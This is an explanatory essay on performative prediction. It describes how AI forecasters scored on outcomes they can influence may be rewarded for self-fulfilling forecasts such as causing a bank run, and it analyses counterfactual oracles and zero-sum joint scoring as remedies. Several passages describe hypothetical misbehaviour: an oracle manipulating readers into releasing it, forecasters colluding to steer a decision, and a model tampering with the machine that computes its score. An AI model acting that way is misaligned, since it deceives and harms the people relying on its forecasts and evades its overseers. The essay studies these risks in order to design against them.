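Oesterheld and colleagues invented this formula as an illustration and did not fit it to real banks. If the newspaper prints 30%, readers stay calmer than that figure implies, and the chance of a run is about 25%. If it prints 80%, the chance is about 82%.

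Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are still accurate after publication. These are called fixed points because the last part of the formula is zero there, so f(p) equals p. An honest AI could print either 10% or 90% about the same bank on the same morning and be right, so asking it to be honest does not settle which it should print.

### The forecast with the best score

The quadratic score is 2p·q − |p|², where p now lists the forecast probabilities of a run and of no run, and q lists the true ones. For a yes-or-no question, it equals one minus twice the Brier score, so both scores rank forecasts the same way, except that better forecasts have higher quadratic scores and lower Brier scores.

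An accurate forecast of 10% makes both lists (0.1, 0.9). The score is then 2 × 0.82 − 0.82, or 0.82. A forecast of certainty makes p equal to (1, 0) and q equal to (0.946, 0.054), which gives 2 × 0.946 − 1, or 0.892. The expected scores in this table are arithmetic from the paper's function, not figures that the paper reports:

| Forecast of a run | True probability after publication | Expected quadratic score |
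|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The three accurate forecasts show that the score rewards making events predictable. A forecast of 60% is as accurate as one of 10%, but it scores far worse because it leaves more uncertainty about whether the bank will fail. Forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally, so the score doesn't favor the forecast under which the bank probably survives.

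The last row shows that the forecast with the best expected score can be inaccurate. No forecast could reduce the uncertainty about the bridge, so misreporting could only worsen the expected score. For the bank, raising the forecast from 90% to 100% adds 0.003 to the expected Brier score for misreporting but cuts the part due to uncertainty from 0.090 to 0.051, so the exaggerated forecast gets a better expected score.

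The log score would rule out a forecast of 100%, because the penalty would be infinite if the bank survived. But the forecast with the best expected score is still about 97%, when the true probability is about 94%. An error of three or five points hardly matters to the bank's customers. They are harmed by the run, which both scores reward the AI for causing.

### How large the errors can be

The readers in the bank example react unusually strongly to the forecast, but the problem also arises when they react less. Suppose that each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the true probability by only five points, and that 60% is the only forecast that matches the probability it produces. Forecasting 100% then makes the true probability 80% and gives an expected Brier score of 0.20, which is better than the 0.24 expected from the accurate forecast of 60%.

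For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, the best forecast satisfies a simple equation, unless it is exactly 0 or 1:

p − f(p) = s × (p − 0.5)

Here s is the forecaster's influence, or how many points the true probability moves for each point the forecast moves. The left side is the error. It is zero only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or the forecast is exactly 50%. At any other accurate forecast, a small exaggeration barely reduces accuracy but makes the outcome a little more predictable.

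Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If readers' reactions follow a smooth function drawn at random from a broad family, the probability that the best report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. This holds for every strictly proper score that is smooth enough, so a developer can't avoid the problem by switching from the Brier score to the log score.

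The researchers show that the error can't exceed the forecast's influence on the outcome multiplied by a number that depends on the score. For yes-or-no questions, their results put that number at 0.5 for the Brier score and about 0.22 for the log score. If raising the forecast by ten points moves the true probability by one point, the forecast with the best expected score is off by at most five points under the Brier score and about two under the log score. Most news questions that developers train on probably involve much less influence than that, since a single model's forecast is unlikely to affect a ceasefire or the choice of a prime minister.

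To see how large the errors are with more outcomes, the researchers generated 1,000 random worlds in which the probabilities of five outcomes depended linearly on the forecast, and solved 948 of them. The average distance between the best forecast and the truth was 0.10, the same as moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Nobody knows how closely these linear worlds match the way real readers react to a forecast.

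When there are only two outcomes and the developer knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence, she can choose a proper scoring rule under which the best report is as close to the truth as she likes. But the rule then has to penalize errors very unequally. With an influence of 0.5 and a permitted error of 0.01 (as a distance between the two lists of probabilities), the researchers' rule penalizes a small error near 67% about 360 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. A model trained with it might learn almost nothing about events with an even chance of happening. The researchers prove that every rule with this guarantee has much the same drawback.

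Even with that rule, the AI would still favour either the highest or the lowest of the accurate forecasts, depending on how the developer wrote the rule. She could write it to favour the bank's survival, but she would first have to decide that survival was the better outcome.

With three or more outcomes, no proper score gives the same guarantee. Suppose the bank may survive alone, sell itself to a rival or fail. A forecaster can shift probability between two of these outcomes in a way that hardly affects the score directly but leads readers to make the result more predictable. The researchers prove that, for any proper score, some reactions by readers will make the highest-scoring forecast inaccurate, and that the largest possible error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence.

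### Adding an audit

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers penalising forecasters who misreport. It models two ways people might respond to a forecast. Under "drift", the true probability moves towards the forecast, as when people who expect inflation spend their money sooner and push prices up. Under "reversion", an extreme forecast pulls the probability back towards 50%. For example, if a forecaster says a candidate is nearly certain to win, some of the candidate's supporters may stay at home.

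The direction of the error depends on the response to the forecast. Under drift, the best-scoring forecast is too extreme, meaning too high when it is above 50% and too low when it is below. Under reversion, it is too cautious. A developer who doesn't know which response to expect can't correct the error, or even tell which proper score would minimize it.

Chan then adds an audit, which is more likely to catch a forecaster the further her report is from the honest one. If the honest forecast is 70% and the true probability drifts a quarter of the way from there towards her report, her best report under the Brier score without an audit is 80%. With an audit whose expected penalty is 4.5 times the squared distance between her report and the honest one, her best report falls to 71%. A heavier penalty brings it closer to 70%, but no finite penalty brings it all the way there.

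Chan removes it by dropping the proper score and paying the forecaster a fixed amount whatever happens. Her report then affects only the expected cost of the audit, and she does best by being honest. This could work for a salaried analyst whose employer can go through her notes, but Chan admits it is unclear how to impose such a cost on an algorithm. The audit also requires someone who can tell what the honest forecast was, and an inaccurate one may look just as plausible. Training a question-answering AI this way would replace the outcome with an auditor's opinion of the answer, which is much like a human rating.

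Chan's standard of honesty also differs from a fixed point. He counts a report as honest if it gives the event's probability before anyone published a forecast. Under reversion, publishing a forecast of 80% that is honest by this standard lowers the true probability to about 69%, so readers who trust the published figure will be wrong.

### Whether training would find such forecasts

The calculations so far assume an answerer that knows how readers will react and picks the forecast with the best expected score. Training on past events does not reward that skill. Turtel and colleagues trained their models on news events that were already over, so nothing the models wrote could change them. A model that forecast a bank run with certainty would have scored well only if the run had happened anyway.

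When people read a forecast before the event, it can affect the outcome that developers later train on. The *FutureWorld* system, which trains on forecasts of future events, could affect its own training outcomes this way if anyone acted on those forecasts before the events resolved.

If developers train only on forecasts that nobody saw before the event resolved, no update can reward the model for influencing its readers. This careful credit assignment may still not solve the problem, because a sufficiently capable model could work out from general knowledge that forecasts can be self-fulfilling, even if no training example showed it.

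Hudson lists four ways in which a model could come to exploit its influence although nobody trained it to:

1. The model may search, comparing several possible forecasts by the score it expects from each. Its developers may have built it to do this, or it may have learned to.
2. Some selection pressure other than the training updates may favour influence. Developers may train many models and keep those with the best scores, or companies may compete for customers with their track records.
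3. A model that trained only on past events may generalise badly when it is deployed and knows that it can affect the outcome.
4. Developers may one day build powerful models by a process that doesn't use gradient-based updates at all.

The third route is the most relevant to the models trained on news, and it resembles the problem at the weather station. An AI that reports what it expects to happen gives the same answers about past events as one that picks whichever forecast will score best. Their answers differ only once somebody reads the forecasts. As with the honest reporter and the imitator, this makes the second, harmful kind of model possible but not necessarily likely.

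There is also a reason to expect the harmless kind. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI trained on historical data might learn to match its forecast to its picture of the world without considering what the forecast will do. If that picture includes readers' reactions, the AI would have to adjust the forecast until the two agreed, which happens only at a fixed point, where the forecast is still accurate after readers react to it. The AI would not be choosing between 10% and 90% to raise its score, though it might still arrive at 90%.

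### Two ways to retrain on published forecasts

A developer who does train on published forecasts can get very different results depending on the algorithm. For example, a news agency might publish forecasts for many banks, with readers who react to each forecast as in the formula. The AI starts by giving each bank a 55% chance of a run, and the agency retrains it every month on whether each bank had one.

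One method takes the outcomes as given and adjusts the forecast to fit them better. After a forecast of 55%, about 54% of the banks suffer a run, so the AI lowers its forecast slightly. The lower forecast calms readers, fewer banks suffer runs the next month, and the AI lowers its forecast again. This repeats until the forecast reaches 10%. If the AI had started at 65%, about 66% of the banks would have suffered a run, and the forecast would have climbed to 90% instead. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this method converges to a fixed point, but which one it reaches depends on the starting forecast.

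The other method, called a policy gradient, tries slightly different forecasts and makes those that score better more likely. Publishing a forecast of 56% gives a better average Brier score (0.2475) than publishing 54% (0.2495), so the update raises the forecast, although 55% was already too high. Each further increase also improves the average score, until the AI announces a 100% chance of a run at every bank. This causes a panic, whereas the first method calms readers despite using the same starting forecast and the same score.

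This matters because several of the news experiments used GRPO, which is a policy-gradient method. Developers need a method like this when a language model reasons in words before giving a number, because the score doesn't vary smoothly with the words. GRPO did no harm in those experiments because the events had already happened.

With live events, the result would depend on which forecasts the algorithm compares. If all the attempts for one bank are close together and the developer scores them against the same outcome, any influence on the bank raises or lowers their scores by about the same amount. Subtracting the group's average, as GRPO does, removes most of that effect, so training would work roughly like the method that takes outcomes as given. But if each bank gets only one forecast and the algorithm compares scores across banks, it rewards the influence in full.

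Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a choice made outside the training updates can also favor forecasts that influence outcomes. Suppose the agency uses the safer method but tries it with several settings, publishes each version's forecasts in a different region and keeps the version with the best total score. The version whose forecasts caused the most predictable results has an advantage, even if no update rewarded it for that. This is a simple case of Hudson's selection pressure, and a developer could create it just by choosing the model with the best record.

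The evidence for this comes from proofs and toy models. No real forecasts yet show a language model learning to cause the events it predicts.

Prediction markets have some protection, according to the same researchers. In their model, the market's forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by how much money each trader has. A trader with a small share of the money can barely move the average, so she does best by predicting accurately. A market of such traders settles close to a fixed point. A trader with a large share may do better by pushing the forecast towards an extreme. The model assumes that traders can affect the event only through the market's forecast, but real people can also affect it in other ways.

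### People who changed an outcome or its record

On 30 October 2025, bettors on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi had money on which words people would say during the quarterly earnings call of Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company. According to Coinbase's *Q3 25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said at the end that he had been tracking the prediction market, then added the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, Blockchain, Staking and Web3" to make sure they were included. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) puts the bets at $84,000, and DL News reports that one user called him a legend.

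Nothing in the transcript suggests that Armstrong had bet on the words. But he recited the list only because the market existed, so the case is still a clear example of a forecast changing the event it predicts. A forecaster could not have predicted this by studying the company's business and its earlier calls. If an AI had answered the same question privately, its answer would not have changed what he said.

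In France, somebody is suspected of altering the readings of the weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, which Polymarket used to settle bets on the highest daily temperature in Paris. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that the sensor's reading suddenly rose to 22°C at around 7 p.m. on 6 April, after averaging 18°C that afternoon. One user won $14,000 by betting on 22°C. The sensor reached 22°C again on 15 April, and a user won $20,000.

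The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that on the second evening, the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C before it jumped to 21.9°C within 12 minutes, while the humidity dropped sharply. Bets on the contracts for the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount for Paris that month.

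Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering. Members of a weather forum speculated about a battery-powered hairdryer, but Kennedy and colleagues say that nobody had confirmed the cause. From 19 April, Polymarket used the station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. This avoids the suspect sensor, but anyone who can reach the new one has the same incentive to tamper with it.

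Bettors may also pressure the people who report an event. The Straits Times mentions an Israeli journalist who says Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem.

An AI that just states probabilities can influence an event only through the people who read its forecasts, so the danger depends on how many readers there are and what they do. It can't warm a thermometer or threaten a journalist, but other people can, and the wrong resolutions they cause would damage its training. If such tampering became common, the AI would learn to predict which sensors people were likely to tamper with.

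## Two designs that take away the reward for influencing events

Two designs avoid rewarding a question-answering AI for the effects of its own forecasts. One scores only the answers that nobody read. The other makes two forecasters compete, so that neither gains when an event becomes easier to predict. Neither design stops a stranger from changing an outcome, for example by warming a thermometer. Both work in theory, but their conditions would be hard to meet, and the experiments so far have used small simulated worlds.

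### Scoring only the hidden answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from its restrictions, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its incentive to manipulate readers. But if its answer were never scored, it would have no incentive to answer well either.

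Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, works like this:

1. The oracle answers a question.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer, with a small probability such as 1%. The researchers call this an erasure.
3. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score.
4. If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the developer switches it off. Only then do people read the answer.

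The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity being predicted, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper score, and I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it isn't. For a number such as a company's profit, the score can be −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F.

An answer that people read gets zero reward whatever it makes them do, so only the hidden cases affect the expected reward. A hidden answer cannot change F, because nobody reads it, so proper scoring's assumption that the forecast does not affect the event holds again. The best answer is E(F | hidden), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

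Suppose the chance of a run on the newspaper's bank is 8% if the paper prints no forecast. An AI scored on its published forecasts would do best by forecasting a 100% chance of a run, but a counterfactual oracle would do best by forecasting 8%. If readers react as in the earlier formula, printing 8% raises the true chance to about 9%. The forecast is then slightly too low, but the oracle gets no reward for raising the chance.

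The design also stops penalizing useful warnings. If a forecast of 20% prompts the county engineer to find other bearings in time, a counterfactual oracle's score doesn't suffer, because she read the answer and only unread answers are scored. The forecast was also useful to her because it gave the probability if she did nothing.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast.

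For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, the right answer for a counterfactual oracle is 6. Once people read that figure, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only forecast that would stay accurate after publication is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

The network learned only from hidden forecasts. Its error on them fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. By the formula, a perfectly trained network would have an average squared error of about 19 on published forecasts, or a typical error of 4.4. Every published forecast would be too low, except the one for the company that earns nothing.

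Someone who knew how readers react could correct this by multiplying each forecast by 1.3, but nobody has such a formula for real investors. An investor who wants to know what the company will earn therefore gets a figure that is accurate only if publication has little effect. The design removes the incentive to cause a boom or a panic, but gives up accuracy about the world in which people read the forecast.

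### What the hidden answers cost

At a hiding rate of 1%, a developer who wants 10,000 scored answers has to collect a million questions. Mantic trained its forecasting model on about 10,000 questions, so 10,000 is a realistic target. Only the questions with hidden answers need to resolve, but all million should be ones that people want answered, and 10,000 of those people will get no answer. Raising the hiding rate to 10% cuts the number of questions to 100,000, but then one person in ten gets no answer, which could be a serious loss if they asked whether a bank is about to fail.

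Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, add that the method is slow and leaves the outcomes of the other 99% of questions unused. A developer could mostly avoid both problems by training on past events first and using hidden answers only for later updates.

Hidden answers have two advantages over training only on past events. The first is that the world changes, so a model trained only on old events gradually becomes less accurate. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* gives the second, which it takes from Paul Christiano. The draw happens after the oracle has answered, so any question may turn out to be a training question. If the oracle can't predict the draw, it can't behave well on training questions and differently on the rest.

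The scoring also limits what people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the draw hides the answer, and passes the result to the automatic scorer. If doctors gave the treatment only after seeing a favourable forecast, there would be no result to score when the answer was hidden.

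Armstrong later offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such an AI. His announcement, *Contest*, describes how a funder could ask which of a million research teams deserves funding. She promises that if the draw hides the AI's answer, she will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare their results. She then asks which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival.

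This could work for an AI that already reasons well about research, but it would be a poor way to train one. With a million teams and a hiding rate of 1%, the oracle would name one of the two funded teams in a hidden round about once every 50 million rounds. If the oracle instead gave a forecast for every team and was scored on its forecasts for the two funded teams, every hidden round would produce a result. The comparison would still be the funder's judgment, though she would make it after seeing a year's work.

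### Answers about a world without the answer

*Contest* concedes that a counterfactual oracle's answer "might not even mean anything real to us", because it describes a world in which the answer is withheld. That world differs little from ours if people would hardly notice the missing answer. It could differ a lot if a newspaper printed the oracle's forecast of a bank's risk every morning. If the space were blank one day, readers might assume the worst and withdraw their money. The oracle would have to include the effect of the blank space in its forecast, so the newspaper would print a high forecast on a day when there was no blank space to alarm readers.

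Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the hidden answer with one from a simpler system that gives fixed probabilities. The oracle would then predict what happens when people read the simple forecast, which is closer to the normal situation. The newspaper could train the oracle by printing the bank's long-run average risk on the randomly chosen days. The oracle still could not affect its own score, and readers would always see a forecast.

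A stranger difficulty came up in the discussion below *Contest*. One entrant proposed that if the answer is hidden, the user should wait a week and then write the most useful message she can to her past self. The oracle would have to predict that message, which might contain scientific results or the location of a disaster. But if a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message instead, and the oracle would accurately pass on the AI's instructions to people in a world where the takeover had not happened. If such messages were chained, the instructions could come from much further in the future.

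The participants found a partial remedy for the chains. Whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead has an answer hidden, its owner stops using oracles for N days. Hidden answers are rare, so insurance could compensate customers for the interruption. The pause would not stop a hostile AI that arose during those N days. The danger seems remote for ordinary questions about bank runs or bridges, because the answer is a single number and the resolver takes the outcome from a public record. The danger grows as answers get longer and as whoever writes the text that the oracle has to match gets more freedom.

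### Asking again, or asking a second oracle

People who get no answer will want to ask again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid doing so. If the first oracle's answer is hidden and people then read a second oracle's answer to the same question, the first oracle's score comes from a world in which people have read a forecast.

The figures below show how much this matters for the fictional company that earns 6 when nobody reads anything. They assume a hiding rate of 1% and readers who react the same way to whichever forecast they see.

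| Arrangement | Best-scoring forecast |
|---|---|
| One oracle, and nobody asks again | 6 |
| People ask a second oracle if the first answer is hidden (first oracle's forecast) | 7.8 |
| Two rival oracles with separate random draws | 10.4 |
| Two rival oracles that share one random draw | 6 |

In the second row, the first oracle expects people to read the second one's forecast of 6 in 99% of the cases that count, so it forecasts the profit that would result. The third row is based on a scenario from Rubi and Johannes, in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes nobody will see its own forecast but people will probably see the other's. The two forecasts are consistent with each other only at about 10.4, which is almost the same as 10.5, the forecast that is accurate after publication.

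This may be fine when forecasting a company's profit, since the published forecast is now nearly right, but in the bank's case it brings back the problem the design was meant to solve. Two rival oracles could settle near a 10% chance of a run or near 90%, and either pair of forecasts would be consistent. Neither oracle would gain by causing a run, but the scoring would not steer them away from the higher pair.

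Rephrased or related questions cause similar leaks. If the draw hides the answer on whether a bank will face a run, but people can read the answer on whether its largest depositor will move her money, they can infer much of what was hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share one draw, with their scores added together, so a developer could hide all the answers about a bank at once if she recognised which questions were related.

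A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* suggests that rival companies could do the equivalent by all using the same random number (last row of the table). They would then withhold their answers at the same time, so none of their forecasts could influence the outcomes used for scoring. The companies would have to agree on when to leave their customers without an answer.

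In *Oracle paper*, a discussion of the design, a reader asks why each oracle shouldn't assume that all later answers will be hidden too. Armstrong replies that such a run of hidden answers would be extremely rare and that the user would probably behave oddly by then. If 1% of answers are hidden, five in a row are hidden once in ten billion attempts. Every published answer would describe the unusual world where this had happened, so he prefers to limit repeated questions.

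Another option is to have the oracle predict a world in which it doesn't exist. Rubi and Johannes object that people in that world would build another oracle, so the prediction would have to include the new oracle's answers. A world in which nobody can build one avoids this problem, but it differs from ours in so many ways that forecasts about it might be of little use. It also isn't obvious how to train an oracle to make such forecasts because, although a developer can hide an answer, she can't make any of her questions resolve in a world without oracles.

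### An AI that plans beyond one answer

The proof that a counterfactual oracle has no reason to manipulate people holds only if the oracle aims solely for its score on the current question. Another reader of *Oracle paper* imagines an oracle that answers every question with the same persuasive message until someone reads it and releases the oracle, which then collects the maximum reward.

Armstrong answers that each question is a separate episode, which ends before anyone reads the answer. The developers define the reward and can train the oracle one episode at a time. The reader objects that this assumes the AI will cooperate. Armstrong's reply settles what is rewarded, but training might still produce a model with longer-term aims that happens to score well on each question.

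Rubi and Johannes think training would plausibly produce, by default, an oracle that considers only the current question, a property they call myopia. One commenter finds this so obvious that he wonders why they discuss anything else. Rubi and Johannes reply that nothing in the training encourages myopia and that nobody can yet guarantee it or test for it. Comments on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* warn that a developer who keeps the most successful of many versions of an oracle can select for one that improves its future scores.

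Even a myopic oracle might reason that other oracles like it will probably give the same answer. A message that frees one oracle could then lead to the release of all of them, including this one, before its episode ends. Rubi and Johannes therefore want an oracle that considers only what its answer causes and ignores what the answer implies about similar systems. They hope training would produce this by default, but an oracle that did consider those implications would behave identically on the training questions.

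The scorer is another weak point. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* recommends keeping the hidden answer in protected storage, producing the outcome label without using it, and comparing the two with a simple formula. Its author first thought this made tampering with the score impossible, but changed their mind in the comments. A model could be optimizing for accuracy or for a good number from the physical machine that computes the score. As long as tampering is impossible, the training scores would be the same in both cases.

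### Asking what each action would lead to

Hiding answers is unnecessary if the forecast already takes the reader's response into account. Suppose the county engineer can order replacement bearings from supplier A or supplier B. She asks for the chance that the bridge opens on time with each supplier, then picks one. The forecasts affect the bridge only through her choice, and each forecast already assumes she has chosen a given supplier.

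But she can choose only one supplier, so only one of the two forecasts gets a score. Hudson explains the consequence with an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. Applied to the bridge, the true chance of opening on time is 50% with supplier A and 25% with supplier B. The engineer picks the supplier with the higher forecast, and the forecaster receives the log score for that forecast.

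| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Engineer's choice | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | −0.69 |
| 20% | 25% | B | −0.56 |

The second score is 0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75. The forecaster does better by understating supplier A's chances, because a 25% chance is easier to predict than an even one. The forecast for B is accurate, so the forecaster's record looks good. The false forecast for A is never scored, and the engineer cannot discover that she chose the worse supplier.

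Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric score fixes this for a single forecaster if the engineer always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, so it gives no extra reward for an open bridge.

Hudson discusses two earlier ways around the result. In the first, the engineer chooses at random instead of always taking the best-looking action. She gives every option some chance and divides the score by the probability of the option she took. If she picks A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, a score for B is multiplied by 100. The probabilities then cancel, so the forecaster expects −0.69 for A plus −0.56 for B, a total of −1.25, whichever supplier she favours. Understating A's chances at 20% lowers the total to −1.48.

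This restores honesty, but the engineer has to be willing to take every option occasionally. That is tolerable when choosing between two suppliers, but not when one option is to reopen the bridge without bearings. Giving the bad options very small probabilities doesn't help much in training, because the developer would need an enormous number of examples before those options came up often enough to teach the model anything.

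The second way gives up symmetry by rewarding the forecaster according to how much the engineer values the result. The forecaster then gains by identifying the best action. But someone has to write down the value of every outcome in advance, which is a large part of the problem of making AI safe. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson's companion post, warns that if the engineer instead reports her satisfaction afterwards, the AI could raise its reward through bribery or threats. Training would also depend on a human rating again.

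### Paying each forecaster for its lead over the other

Hudson's solution uses two forecasters and rewards each one with its score minus the other's. With more than two, each gets its score minus the average of the rest. The rewards always add up to zero. If the engineer picks the supplier with the more predictable outcome, both raw scores rise equally, so the difference between them doesn't change.

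She also needs a rule for disagreements. In the basic version, she believes the more favourable forecast for each supplier. Here is what happens in the bridge example, where any figure not mentioned is honest:

| First forecaster | Second forecaster | Choice | First's payment | Second's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| Gives A 20% | Honest | A | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| Gives B 60% | Honest | B | −0.25 | +0.25 |
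| Gives A 20% | Gives A 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the first forecaster understates A's chances, as it did successfully when it was alone. The engineer believes the other forecaster's 50%, chooses A anyway and scores the false figure. In the third row, exaggerating B's chances changes her choice, but she then scores the exaggerated figure. In the last row, both forecasters understate A's chances and she makes the wrong choice. Their agreement can't last if each pursues its own payment, because either could earn 0.22 by switching to the honest figure.

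Hudson proves the general result in a similar way. In an equilibrium, neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Each forecaster can secure an expected payment of at least zero, and the payments sum to zero, so both must expect exactly zero in any equilibrium. If a bad option looked better than the best one truly is, one of the forecasters could profit by reporting honestly on it. If both forecasters made the best option look worse than it is, either could profit by reporting honestly on that option. In every equilibrium, the engineer therefore takes the action she would choose if she knew the true probabilities, and both forecasts for that action are honest.

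Trusting the optimist prevents a forecaster from blocking the best option with a prediction of disaster that never gets tested. Hudson shows that averaging also works with exactly two forecasters, if the engineer's preferences meet a mild consistency condition. With three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others.

The forecasts for actions the engineer rejects can be somewhat inaccurate. If they were wildly wrong, the other forecaster could profit by getting her to try one of those actions. This inaccuracy matters to a developer who wants to use the forecasts to train another AI on what would have happened. The developer can get honest forecasts for more actions by choosing at random among those she finds acceptable. Unlike the earlier random method, this never requires a disastrous action. Another rule gives forecasters an incentive to be honest about every action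 by always choosing one on which they disagree, but with any small error in the forecasts, it chooses more or less at random.

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scores, only this kind of zero-sum score gives the guarantee. A developer who trains two forecasters in some other way shouldn't expect that having two is enough to keep them honest.

### Actions that leave room for influence

The list of actions has to be detailed. Hudson describes a professor who asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants. If he doesn't specify the dish, a forecaster can still influence the result. If it predicts that he won't enjoy the meal, he may order something cheap. For the bridge, "order from supplier A" doesn't specify whether the engineer pays for express delivery, and she might decide to pay for it after seeing a low forecast.

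Adding details produces a huge number of options, but she doesn't have to compare them all. She can split them in half, ask what would happen if she chose from each half, keep the better half, and repeat. A million options need only 20 such comparisons. The forecasters have to work out which option she would end up with, and Hudson proves that they still have an incentive to be honest. She could even use a single comparison, by asking a separate forecaster which option she will choose and then comparing that option with all the rest together.

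### When the forecasters know different things

The proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* shows why this assumption matters with the hypothetical example of an uninformed competitor that considers every outcome equally likely.

In the bridge example, suppose the second forecaster always answers 50% and the engineer averages the two forecasts. If the first forecaster is honest, the engineer chooses A and both forecasters get the same score. If the first forecaster gives A only 20%, the averages are 35% for A and 37.5% for B, so the engineer chooses B and the first forecaster leads by 0.13. The second forecaster always scores −0.69, and subtracting that constant from the first forecaster's score doesn't change what it gains from the trick, so the gain is the same as it was without a competitor.

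Real forecasters will differ in less extreme ways, and each will gain when the engineer chooses an action whose outcome it can predict better than its rival can. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a payment rule that would work with private information and now doubts that one exists. Part of the difficulty is that the engineer's choice reveals information about the forecasts. If she picks A, the other forecaster probably gave it a favourable forecast, so the best forecast for A is one that assumes she picked it.

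Two copies of the same model would have the same information, but the design works only if each copy treats the other's answer as fixed. If a copy instead expects its twin to give whatever answer it gives, it expects zero reward from every answer and gains nothing by being honest. Hudson says that ensuring a model reasons in the required way is an open problem. Rubi and Johannes place the same condition on a safe counterfactual oracle.

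Forecasters whose only goal is to maximize their own payments have no reason to collude, because they can't both gain. But if both also had the goal of getting the engineer to choose supplier B, they could agree to understate A's chances without reducing either one's payment, as in the last row of the table of payments. The design removes the reward for steering her but doesn't detect forecasters that steer her for some other purpose.

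A reader of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* worried that competing forecasters might try to make the world less predictable. Hudson answers that this would hurt both forecasters equally, so the effects would cancel out. The reader also imagined a forecaster that bets against the favourite in an election and bribes him to withdraw. Hudson agrees that the forecaster would be rewarded for this, and relies on forecasters being unable to act except by making predictions.

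### Experiments in a toy world

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker was more likely to pick an action if the forecasts made it look better. The training deliberately rewarded the models for improving their scores by influencing this choice.

Models trained alone learned to influence the decision. Their forecasts became most accurate for whichever action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all the actions improved early and then fell sharply, and the benefit to the decision-maker stopped growing. With zero-sum payments, both accuracy and the benefit kept rising. This held whether a model competed with an exact copy of itself or with a version whose forecasts differed slightly because training randomly switched off parts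 of the network.

In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to influence the choice. Having each model compete with an exact copy of itself reduced this behavior about as well as directly removing the reward for influence, which is like training on past events. Having it compete with a slightly different version reduced the behavior faster and further, perhaps because the decision-maker then tried a wider range of actions. The main results changed little with the Brier score, with more than two forecasters, or with models first trained on historical data.

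These results show that ordinary training can find the honest solution in a simple world, even when the two sets of forecasts differ a little. They give little evidence about large differences in knowledge, because both competitors came from the same model. None of the experiments on either design used a language model, and Hudson calls for tests with real-world data.

Language models pose a further problem for the method, because most of their training data comes from events their forecasts could not affect. In the comments on the companion post, Hudson suggests adding training exercises where a simple AI makes decisions based on the model's forecasts. The model might learn to be honest only in those exercises, although Hudson thinks that would be an unnatural lesson to draw.

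### Choosing between the designs

| | Counterfactual oracle | Joint scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | What happens if nobody reads this? | What happens if we take each action? |
| Influence it stops rewarding | Anything the answer does through its readers | Steering the choice between listed actions |
| Influence that can remain | Other published forecasts, later questions | Details left out of the actions, gaps in a rival's knowledge |
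| Answers that get a score | Only the hidden ones, perhaps 1% | The forecast for the chosen action, every time |
| Needs from the resolver | Scoring that never reveals the answer | A record of the action taken and its result, made without favouring either forecaster |

The counterfactual oracle suits the newspaper better because thousands of readers decide separately whether to withdraw their money, and no list of actions covers everything they might do. Joint scoring suits a central bank deciding whether to guarantee the deposits, because it can compare the chance of a run with and without a guarantee and will see the result of its choice.

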